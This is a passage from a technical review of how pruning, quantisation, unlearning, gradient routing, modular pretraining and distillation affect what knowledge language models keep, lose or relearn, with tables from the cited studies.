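Pruning could hurt performance on a new task because it deletes whatever the removed weights stored and because it leaves the model fewer weights to learn with. To separate these effects, the researchers set the same weights to zero in a second version but let them change again during fine-tuning, so the model lost the stored information but kept its full capacity. In a third version, they pruned random weights instead of the smallest ones. Accuracies are averages over the five tasks.

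| Weights removed | Original training loss | Pruned (%) | Zeroed but trainable (%) | Randomly pruned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.82 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.1 |
| 40% | 1.93 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 81.2 |
| 60% | 2.25 | 85.6 | 85.7 | 75.6 |
| 80% | 3.44 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| 90% | 5.83 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 65.7 |

(The training losses are for the pruned and zeroed versions. Random pruning gave higher losses.)

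At 60% sparsity, restoring the model's capacity made almost no difference, so the drop in accuracy came from lost information. At 90%, restoring capacity recovered 4.5 of the 13.8 points lost to pruning. It helped more on the largest datasets, raising accuracy from 81.1% to 87.5% on one with 363,000 training examples. On the smallest, with 8,500, the model scored 69.1% with or without restored capacity. Many other badly damaged models got the same score, which is probably what a model gets by always giving the same answer. The models with restored capacity were also trained for more passes through the data, usually 13 instead of 3, so capacity may not account for the whole gain.

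The missing information mattered more for some tasks than others. As sparsity rose from 50% to 80%, the zeroed model lost about one point on recognising duplicate questions but eight on judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

In these experiments, fine-tuning the network before pruning it did not improve the final accuracy. Fine-tuning first could have helped by enlarging the weights that matter for the new task so that they survived, but it changed fewer than 6% of the choices about which weights to prune. The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular task needs it.

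Iofinova and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks, pruned on ImageNet with existing methods, on 12 other image datasets. They either froze the network and trained a new linear classifier, or fine-tuned all the remaining weights. At 80% or 90% sparsity, at least one pruning method almost always matched or beat the unpruned network.

"At least one" makes the result look better than any single method would, because the researchers picked the best method for each dataset using the same test accuracy that they reported. Individual methods differed a great deal, as WoodFisher and AC/DC show. WoodFisher removes weights from a trained network in steps, using an estimate of how much each removal will raise the loss. AC/DC alternates between pruned and unpruned phases during training. At 80% sparsity, their ImageNet accuracies were 76.7% and 76.2%, compared with 76.8% for the unpruned network. On a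 dataset of aircraft models, with the network frozen, WoodFisher scored about 40% and AC/DC about 55%, while the unpruned network scored 49%.

WoodFisher preserved performance on the original task almost perfectly but made aircraft models much harder to identify from the last layer, whereas AC/DC made them easier to identify. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that methods like AC/DC act as a kind of regularisation and produce more robust features. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks with similar ImageNet accuracy had very different frozen features.

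Full fine-tuning reversed the ranking. WoodFisher was at or near the top on every dataset, with results close to the unpruned network's, while AC/DC fell considerably behind on aircraft. At 90% sparsity, AC/DC had deleted every weight in 8.5% of the network's filters (the units that detect local patterns), compared with 2.0% for WoodFisher. A filter can learn something new during fine-tuning only if it has some weights left. So WoodFisher made the network's features less useful to a linear classifier but did little harm to the network as a starting point for fine-tuning.

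The two studies found losses at different sparsity levels, but in both, fine-tuned performance on new tasks began to fall at about the point where performance on the original task did. With full fine-tuning, transfer in Iofinova and colleagues' networks closely followed ImageNet accuracy, which had barely fallen at 80% sparsity. BERT's loss on its original text was already rising at 40%, probably because BERT had fewer weights to spare. It has about 110 million weights and trained on some 3.3 billion words, or 30 words per weight, whereas ResNet-50 has about 20 weights for each training photograph. Gordon and colleagues similarly propose that the largest dataset a model has learned from limits how far it can be pruned, though they say they would need experiments with smaller pre-training datasets to be confident. MobileNet, an image classifier with far fewer weights than ResNet-50, matched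 its unpruned version only up to about 75% sparsity.

The two studies also used different methods. Gordon and colleagues used one simple method, and better ones might have preserved BERT's transfer at higher sparsity. Neither study supports the general claim that pruning leaves transfer unharmed, because the result depends on how close the network is to its limit and on whether training on the new task can change the weights.

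### Stored facts and the use of context

Language models can draw an answer from their weights or from the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, tested which of these abilities pruning damages first. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters, mainly with SparseGPT, and did not retrain them afterwards. SparseGPT prunes one layer at a time, removing some weights and adjusting the rest to change the layer's outputs on a small sample of text as little as possible.

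The researchers asked trivia questions with no other information, then asked questions together with a passage that contained the answer. In a third test, the passage contradicted what the model had probably learned. If the passage gave a made-up author for a novel, the model had to reply with that name. Finally, they put labelled examples of an invented classification rule in the prompt and asked the model to apply the rule to a new case. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the unpruned models' in relative terms, so a score of 60% could fall to 57%.

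| Test | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | weights | 30% |
| WebQuestions, question only | weights | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | passage or weights | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with a passage | passage or weights | 60% |
| Passage that contradicts the known answer | passage | 70% |
| Linear rule taught by examples | examples | 60% |

Pruning damaged the recall of facts long before it damaged the use of context. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared separately trained models of different sizes, so it is not specific to the pruning method. It also appeared in models trained on very different amounts of text relative to their size, from 5.5 tokens per parameter for the larger OPT model to 77 for the smaller LLaMA model.

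This may be because models use the same procedures for following context with almost every text, while each fact matters for only a few. The test with contradictory passages is less clear evidence than the others, because a model that can no longer recall the real author has less to override, and damage to its memory may have helped it pass.

The trivia results measure whether a model produces the right answer, but Gekhman and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues found that a model can encode a fact without producing it. A pruned model that fails a question may have lost the fact, or it may still rank the right answer above wrong ones while generating something else. Running a test like Gekhman and colleagues' before and after pruning would show how often each happens.

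Newer results cast doubt on how well pruned models use information in the prompt. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) tested 72 models, including two with 2:4 pruning. This method removes two of every four neighbouring weights, giving 50% sparsity in a regular pattern that some hardware can exploit.

| Model | School maths problems (%) | Sorting numbers (%) |
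|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.45 | 60.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned | 51.86 | 15.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.84 | 23.11 |
| Mistral 7B, pruned | 30.30 | 9.94 |

Sorting numbers and solving maths problems don't require stored facts about the world, because the prompt supplies the numbers and quantities. Based on Jin and colleagues' results, models at 50% sparsity should still handle information in the prompt well. These models did not, which may be partly because the 2:4 pattern must remove two weights from each group of four, even if three are important.

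Task length probably matters too. Copying an answer from a passage takes one retrieval, but a maths problem may take eight steps in a row. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the whole solution is right about 85% of the time (0.98<sup>8</sup>). Pruning that lowers the success rate of each step to 92% might look like minor damage on a short task, but only about 51% of the eight-step solutions would be right. Real steps are not independent, but small losses can accumulate in this way.

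Sloppy formatting is unlikely to explain the drop in maths. Srivastava and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo grade the maths answers, and it agreed with human graders on all 100 answers they checked from the unpruned Llama model. If the pruned versions had less practice at following instructions in later training, that could explain some of the drop. The pruned models took up as much disk space as the originals (15 gigabytes for Llama), so using them in this form would reduce accuracy without saving storage.

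### How many bits of knowledge a weight holds

Quantisation keeps all the weights, so its effect on facts depends on how many of each weight's bits the model uses. Morris and colleagues' estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, described earlier, is the most that their models could memorise from random sequences. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, instead measured factual knowledge by training models on invented biographies, with details such as each person's birthplace and employer, and calculating how many bits of this knowledge a model could reproduce. If there are 300 possible employers, knowing one person's employer is worth log<sub>2</sub> 300, or about 8.2 bits.

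Their models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact roughly 1,000 times during training, and closer to 1 bit after about 100 exposures. Both figures are lower than Morris and colleagues' estimate. This is unsurprising, since a model has to connect each fact to a name in order to reproduce it, and the text around the facts also takes up capacity. The two studies used different models and training methods, so the gap between their estimates does not measure how much capacity is needed to make knowledge retrievable.

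In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, rounding a trained model's weights to 8 bits left its capacity for storing facts at 2 bits per parameter, while rounding them to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7. The 8-bit model could therefore hold 0.25 bits of knowledge per bit of storage, and the 4-bit model about 0.18.

| Bits per weight | Knowledge per parameter (bits) | Share of stored bits that hold knowledge |
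|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 17.5% |

By these figures, a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 3.5 gigabytes and can hold about 4.9 billion bits of facts. A model with half as many parameters at 8 bits takes up the same space and can hold 7 billion. But the figures describe models trained until they could hold no more facts. A model below that limit might lose far less at 4 bits, and more careful rounding could also reduce the loss.

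Morris and colleagues compared training in 16 and 32 bits, so their results do not show what happens at 8 or 4. Still, a weight stored in b bits can hold at most b bits of information. If a model has memorised 3.6 bits per parameter, rounding its weights to 2 bits must destroy at least 1.6 bits per parameter, whatever the method. Rounding to 4 bits could in principle keep everything, but would leave a margin of only 0.4 bits per parameter for errors.

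An informal experiment on transfer had a similar result. In *The Curious Case of Developmental BERTology*, Wang (2020) rounded the pre-trained weights of BERT and related models. He then adapted the models to MRPC, the paraphrase task that Aghajanyan and colleagues used, by choosing which weights to delete and leaving the rest unchanged. The score is F1, which combines the share of paraphrases the model finds with the share of its reported paraphrases that are correct.

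| Model | Unrounded | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.904 | 0.906 | 0.894 | 0.812 |
| BERT-Large | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.846 | 0.812 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.864 | 0.812 |

The identical scores at 2 bits almost certainly come from models labelling every pair a paraphrase. All the models kept their scores at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the BERT models did and the RoBERTa models did not. Wang takes this as a sign that a few bits per weight might describe what the models learned in pre-training. However, the choice of which weights to delete also adds as much as one bit per weight, and the training examples determine that choice. Without the same experiment on random weights, the scores do not distinguish what the models already stored from what they learned through the deletions.

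### When rounding brings knowledge back

Quantisation can also restore knowledge that a developer thought was gone. In unlearning, developers train a finished model further so that it stops producing certain content, such as the text of a copyrighted book. They usually change the weights only slightly, because large changes would damage the model's other abilities.

Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. If the developer then quantises the model to a grid with steps of 0.1, both the old and new values round to 0.5, so the edit is lost. When this happens to most of the weights, the quantised model is nearly the same as a quantised copy of the original. That copy retains most of the content that unlearning was meant to remove, so the quantised unlearned model does too.

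*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports this effect across several quantisation methods and benchmarks. In one example, the quantised model's retention of the supposedly forgotten knowledge returned to about 89%. With unlearning methods that also try to protect a model's other abilities, models retained on average 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantisation to 4 bits. Much less of the knowledge returned at 8 bits. Over the same range of values, an 8-bit grid has steps about one seventeenth the size of a 4-bit grid's, so a step of 0.1 becomes roughly 0.006, and the change from 0.52 to 0.54 survives.

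The rounding argument needs a qualification, because rounding enlarges some small edits. A change from 0.54 to 0.56 crosses a boundary, so the rounded weight moves from 0.5 to 0.6. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, an edit of 0.02 crosses a boundary in one weight out of five, and each of those moves by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore replaces many small, coordinated changes with fewer, larger ones in weights that happened to lie near a boundary. The evidence that the unlearning fails is the knowledge the quantised models show, since the fact that most weights end up unchanged does not prove it by itself.

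That evidence is unusually clean as a test of latent capability, because rounding to the nearest grid point uses no examples that could teach the model anything. The quantised weights follow entirely from the unlearned weights, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the unlearned weights already. (Some quantisation methods adjust their rounding on a sample of text, and for those the researcher has to check that the sample does not contain the forgotten content.)

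*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* proposes making larger edits by unlearning with a higher learning rate, so that more weights change enough to round to a different value when the model is quantised. Making such large edits throughout the model would harm its other abilities, so the method first estimates which parts matter most for the content to be forgotten and changes only those. Coarser quantisation would require still larger edits, and an edit that survives quantisation may still hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Developers who release a compressed model, or whose users can compress it themselves, would have to test the unlearning on the compressed versions as well as the original.

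## Pruning a general model down to one skill

Developers usually prune a model to make it smaller while keeping everything it can do. Someone who needs only one skill, such as writing Python, could instead keep the units used for that skill and delete the rest, hoping to remove the unwanted skills too. This can work only if different skills use different units. Michaud and colleagues tested whether small parity networks separate skills in this way, and used pruning to make specialists from a digit classifier and a language model.

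### Scoring the units

A unit matters to a skill if deleting it changes how well the network performs that skill. Michaud and colleagues set a unit's incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias to zero, measure the average loss on examples of the wanted skill, and define the unit's ablation score as

s = |loss without the unit − loss with it|.

They then delete units, starting with the lowest score, until the network is as small as they want.

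Suppose the loss on Python is 0.30, and deleting each of four units alone gives losses of 0.90, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.25. Each unit's score is the size of the change in loss, so the scores are 0.60, 0.01, 0 and 0.05, and halving the network means deleting the second and third units. The fourth stays, although the network does better without it, because the score ignores the direction of the change. If two units do the same job and either is enough, both score zero, so the method may delete both even though the network needs one of them.

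Measuring every score directly means running the examples once for each unit, which takes too long in a language model. Michaud and colleagues estimate the scores from the gradient instead:

ŝ = |Σ (∂L/∂θ<sub>i</sub>) · (−θ<sub>i</sub>)|,

where the sum runs over the unit's weights θ<sub>i</sub>. The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with a weight, and deleting the unit changes that weight by −θ<sub>i</sub>. For a unit with weights 0.5 and −2 and derivatives −0.2 and 0.01, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. One gradient calculation gives estimates for all the units.

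The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero, which can be badly wrong. If the loss were ½(w − 1)² and w were 0.9, the estimate would be 0.09, but deleting w would raise the loss by 0.495. In a check on one batch of Python files, the logarithms of the estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.80 for units in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.2-1B. For dimensions of the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to, the correlation was only 0.05.

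The researchers also tried to make networks easier to prune by first training them further on the wanted skill with a penalty called the group lasso. The training loss becomes

L + λ Σ<sub>g</sub> √(Σ<sub>i in g</sub> θ<sub>i</sub>²),

where each group g contains all the weights of one unit. A unit with weights 3 and 4 has a norm of 5 and so adds 5λ to the loss. With plain gradient descent, the penalty by itself takes the same amount off every unit's norm at each step. If that amount is 0.001, a unit with a norm of 0.5 reaches zero after 500 steps, while a unit with a norm of 5 falls only to 4.5. Weight decay that took the large unit to 4.5 would take the small one to 0.45, so it would empty neither. Units that the wanted skill relies on resist the penalty because shrinking them raises the loss. Units that serve only other skills have nothing to hold them up, since the training data no longer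 contains those skills.

### Two skills in one parity network

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on two composite parity skills and their components. One composite skill was to find the parity of nine of the 18 task bits, and the second was to find the parity of the other nine. They then pruned each network to keep one skill, using scores from 2,000 examples of that skill, and gave the network 1,000 steps of recovery training on it.

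Deleting units quickly reduced accuracy on the wanted skill, but recovery training made it possible to prune much further. The recovery is good evidence that the skill had partly survived, because 1,000 steps on composite examples are too few to learn it from scratch, which is a clearer baseline than studies of relearning usually have.

The unwanted skill often survived pruning too. The researchers pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to restore 98% accuracy on the wanted skill. A little more training could then often restore part of the unwanted skill. How entangled the skills were depended on the random seed. In some networks, pruning for one skill removed the other, while in others some units had high ablation scores for both.

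Group-lasso training had a much clearer effect. After 10,000 steps on the wanted skill with λ set to 0.001, the researchers could delete more units without losing that skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any sparsity. They could not recover it even when they deleted few units, so the training must have removed it before the pruning began. Some of the effect may come from ordinary forgetting, because 10,000 steps on one skill could damage another even without the group-lasso penalty. Repeating the training with λ at zero would show how much the penalty added.

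### More features than units

Skills can share units because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and represents three features as the directions

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are 120 degrees apart. To detect a feature, the next layer takes a weighted sum of the two units, with the feature's direction as the weights. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. After a ReLU only the 1 for A remains, so the network reads all three correctly. If A and B are present together, each reads as about 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore costs little as long as the features seldom occur together, as one would expect of features for unrelated skills.

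But it makes pruning difficult, because a developer who wants to keep A and B but remove C cannot do so by deleting a unit. If the second unit is deleted, B and C both become (−0.5, 0), and the network can no longer distinguish them. Deleting the first unit removes A and leaves B and C easy to distinguish.

The parity networks probably had enough units to keep their six component skills apart, since each skill needs only a handful, so superposition may not be what entangled them. Michaud and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ordinary training does not reward a network for keeping a skill in particular units. If spreading features across units gives the same loss as separating them, the network may end up with either arrangement, depending on its initial weights. Spare parameters therefore allow separation but do not cause it, whereas the group lasso favours concentrating a skill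 in few units.

### Making small specialists

Michaud and colleagues started with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and classified 98.7% of test images of handwritten digits correctly. They wanted much smaller networks that could classify the even digits with 97% accuracy. They pruned the large network in two ways, distilled it into a new small one, and trained a small network from scratch, then compared the results.

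Both pruning methods generally produced smaller networks from fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Those two alternatives could not consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden units, while aggressive pruning could. The group lasso was highly sensitive to its settings. Cutting the network to its final size quickly and spending the remaining training on recovering lost performance often worked best.

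The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B and Python files from GitHub. Deleting even a small share of feed-forward units raised the loss quickly. Training with a group-lasso penalty reduced this damage but made the unpruned model slightly worse. Pruning without the penalty and then training a little more on Python could also recover the lost performance, and this simpler procedure was more efficient overall. For a given final size, it needed much less data to reach a given loss than training a new model did, whether or not the new model was distilled from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

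The design of this comparison favours pruning, because the pruned model starts with weights that someone else trained on a huge amount of text, and the data count includes only the Python used afterwards. The distilled models started from random weights. The researchers also did not adjust the training settings for each model size, so they describe the result as tentative. The result is useful to a developer who already has a suitable general model, but it does not show that pruning would take less training overall if the general model's own training were counted.

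Pruning components by estimated score did less damage at first than pruning at random, but recovery training closed the gap. In one comparison, with 50% of feed-forward units and 20% of residual dimensions removed, the model pruned by score had recovered the original loss of about 1.3 after 5,365 steps, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. The estimates for residual dimensions were almost unrelated to the true scores, so random choices could hardly do worse there. The estimates for feed-forward units were fairly good, so the result there suggests that the model's knowledge of Python is widely spread. Similarly, a random fifth of the units in the ResNet-50 layer did nearly as well as the whole layer.

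If a random selection of units keeps enough to restore Python, it may keep enough to restore other skills too. Michaud and colleagues did not test the pruned digit classifiers on odd digits, or the pruned language models on anything except predicting Python. The two experiments therefore show that pruning makes small models that are good at one skill, but not that these models have lost their other skills.

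### Removing one skill and keeping the rest

A developer may want the reverse, a general model that lacks one skill. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, score each unit by how active it is on two sets of text:

score = average |activation| on text to forget / (average |activation| on text to retain + ε),

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A unit with an average activity of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores about 3, and one with 0.9 on both scores about 1. The method deletes the units with the highest scores. In most experiments it deleted 2% of the feed-forward units at a time and then recalculated the scores, because other parts of a model sometimes take over a deleted unit's job.

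In the largest OPT model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 35% also lowered accuracy on general text by 5%. When the reduction on code reached about 80%, the reduction on general text was 20%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder than removing code while keeping general text, as one would expect if programming languages share features.

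How well the method worked also depended on the model and on which units it deleted. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on general text.

| Model | Deleting feed-forward units | Deleting attention units |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |

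Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, because it encourages redundancy, but now suggest that it makes units more specialised. The models also differ in other ways, including their training text, so comparing these four cannot settle whether dropout has this effect. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a better test.

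These results show that units are specialised to some degree, which fits the finding that scored pruning of Llama-3.2-1B did less damage than random pruning before recovery. They don't show that the coding skill was gone. Pochinkov and Schoots think their method is more likely to erase a behaviour than to hide it, but they did not retrain the models to check, because of the cost.

Pruning can also help other unlearning methods. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) compares ways to make an image classifier forget one class with retraining it from scratch without that class, which takes 96 minutes. On a measure of forgetting where the retrained model scores 100, fine-tuning on the remaining classes scored about 50 in a dense model and 58 in a model with 95% of its weights removed. Fine-tuning the dense model with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights scored 96. Both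 kinds of fine-tuning took about six minutes, and the penalised model's test accuracy was 1.35 points below the retrained model's. As in the parity networks, adding a sparsity penalty while training on what the model should keep worked much better than sparsity alone. Here too, the scores measure only what the model does immediately after unlearning, and it might still relearn the class quickly.

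### Concepts that come back

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did retrain their pruned models. They first trained small language models for three epochs to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked all the units by how differently they responded to location words and other words. They set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the models on the task again. The table gives F1 scores for all types of name.

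| Model | Units pruned | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | location | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2 | location | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2 | random | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost almost all its ability and regained most of it within two epochs. Lo and colleagues found that location words were now most prominent in somewhat earlier layers, and that the units which took over had often already responded to related words. One unit that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese" after two epochs, and after eight it responded strongly to "Bronze" again as well as to "Maltese". A unit can thus combine an old concept with a returning one, which would make either harder to prune later.

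The quick recovery is weaker evidence that knowledge survived pruning than it looks. The two epochs of retraining were two thirds as long as the training that first taught the models the task, and the data included labelled locations. DistilGPT2 ended up better than it had been before pruning, so some of the gain must have been new learning. Random pruning also hurt DistilGPT2 far more than pruning the location units, which suggests that the ranking did not find the units this model most needed for the task. And because the ranking is relative, some units always come out as the most responsive to locations, however weakly they respond. The experiment does show that a model can relearn a concept with ordinary training after losing half of its units, chosen for their response to that concept.

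*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that current unlearning methods fail once an attacker trains the model for a few steps, and that models are not organised in a way that suits removing capabilities precisely. Several groups have therefore tried to organise models that way from the start.

### Reserving units for a skill during training

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) controls which parts of a network learn from which examples. Every training example passes through the network as usual and produces a loss. The developer then multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. A mask value of 1 lets a part of the network learn from the example, and 0 prevents it. To make a skill removable, the developer adds extra units to the model, uses the mask to direct learning from examples of that skill into those units,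 and deletes them after training.

In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder trained on the second 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. They note that without routing, a network trained on only one of these groups of digits also encodes the other well enough to reconstruct it. Routing therefore prevented a latent feature that normally appears.

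Routing can work even when the developer labels only some of the relevant examples. In a model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They call this absorption, and suggest that the labelled examples create features in the reserved units that also help to predict related, unlabelled examples. That would leave less error to drive the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

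Absorption is gradient routing's main advantage over data filtering, which removes labelled examples before training but lets the model learn from any unlabelled ones it misses. The researchers tested this by trying to make models forget how to write children's stories about trees and forests. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of this ability than filtering, both before and after the models were retrained on 64 of the stories. But gradient routing also made the models worse at other stories. When all the forest stories were labelled, filtering resisted retraining best.

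Their largest experiment routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general educational text, so the units held much more than virology. After 32 steps of repair on general text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two virology documents, the loss remained 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. The difference suggests that the model had lost some of its knowledge of virology, but retraining on two documents is a weak attempt to recover it.

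### Cleaner cuts

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) changed the method so that less knowledge reaches the wrong units. Text labelled for removal still passes through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual.

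They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. After removing these, they trained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. They retrained two other kinds of model in the same way: models trained on filtered data, and a model that had unlearned biology through RMU, a method applied after training that corrupts a model's internal representations of the unwanted text.

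| How the model lost biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 |
| Routing, then deleting the reserved weights | 350 | 92 |

The biology articles contained about 137 million tokens (3.7% of 3.7 billion). RMU's model needed about a tenth of that amount to relearn the subject, while the routed model needed about two thirds. This suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge and that routing had kept most of it out of the remaining weights. The routed model was also slightly worse at general text, which could have slowed its relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally good at general text, its later progress matched that of the model trained without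 biology articles, so its small lead over that model in the table may mean little. Routing also took 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same loss on general text.

To measure absorption, the researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish and reserved a few units for Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved units, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training included 965,000 tokens of Spanish, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But most Spanish and English words differ, so a skill that resembles the ones a developer wants to keep would probably leak more.

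Other labelling errors may be harder to tolerate. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reserves units for memorising passages that the training data repeats. This works across a range of model sizes, but each repetition of a passage must use the same reserved units. The method isolated memorisation less well when half of the passage labels were inconsistent.

### One model with several removable skills

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give a language model a separate module for each of several subjects. If h is the input to a feed-forward layer, the layer computes

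output = E<sub>1</sub>(h) + m<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>(h) + … + m<sub>N</sub>E<sub>N</sub>(h).

E<sub>1</sub> is the large core, which is always on. Each of the others is a small module for one subject, with a switch m that is 1 (on) or 0 (off). Virology text, for example, passes through the core and the virology module. Training on this text always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core. After training, a developer can switch each module on or off for different users without training another model.

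Roland and colleagues' main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The training data had about 40 million tokens for each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. They measured what a model knows by its compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means that nothing is missing, and a lower ratio on a removed subject means better removal. With complete labels, switching off the modules gave about the same results as training a separate model on filtered data for each combination of subjects. When only half of the data had labels, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering.

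Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is ordinary English, which the core needs, so a ratio of 0.60 is less high than it may look for a subject the model is supposed to lack. The researchers suggest that this is also why removal appeared to improve as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A small model improves on any subject mostly by learning general language, while a larger one also learns specialised facts, which removal can take away.

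Resistance to relearning also increased with size, but the test became easier to pass because every attempt to restore a subject used about 0.5 million tokens. That is roughly 1.3% of the text on one subject for the 800-million-parameter model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. Only one model of each kind was trained at 2 and 5 billion parameters, so the results at those sizes are less certain.

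A simpler method did about as well when all the data had labels. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each subject. This keeps the subjects out of the main model because it never trains on them. But performance usually fell when they switched on several adapters at once, whereas the modules still worked together. The adapters also had the same weakness as filtering, since any unlabelled virology text ended up in the main model's training data.

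*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to later training. An adapter absorbs unwanted behaviour, and the developer then removes the adapter. The paper uses models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, and up to 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues had earlier tested routing in reinforcement learning with an agent that had to reach one kind of square on a small grid and avoid another. With reliable labels for 5% of the squares, routing did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as many labels.

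None of these methods can cleanly separate skills that depend on the same knowledge. Designing a vaccine and designing a pathogen both require an understanding of viruses, so switching off a module that holds this knowledge removes it for both uses. Roland and colleagues list this as a limit of every method that controls access by removing capabilities. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, calls the results preliminary, has not used the modules in production models, and is not sure it ever will. Developers would also have to adopt the modules before pretraining, so an existing model would need another approach, such as unlearning the skill and then distilling the result into a new network.

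## Distilling a model into fresh weights

A pruned model keeps some of the large model's weights, along with anything they store beyond what the task needs. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it should not learn a skill that never affects those outputs.

For each input, distillation usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q:

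KL = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln(p<sub>i</sub> / q<sub>i</sub>).

If the teacher assigns 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to "cat", "lynx" and "lorry", and the student assigns 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the divergence is about 0.12. It is zero only when the two agree. The formula uses only the teacher's and student's output probabilities, so removing the two numbers that the toy gender classifier's score ignores would not change the targets it gives a student.

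The student may still end up with latent features similar to the teacher's. It starts with its own random features and builds others for the task, so race could be as readable from a distilled gender classifier as from its teacher. Distillation seems more likely to remove knowledge that a network has to learn from specific data, such as a language or a body of facts.

### Two students with the same answers

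Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English alone, and called it the oracle because it shows how a model without any Korean behaves. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a model with random weights, to match the oracle's probabilities on both English and Korean text. Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly, so the bilingual model ended up predicting Korean about as badly as a model that had never seen it.

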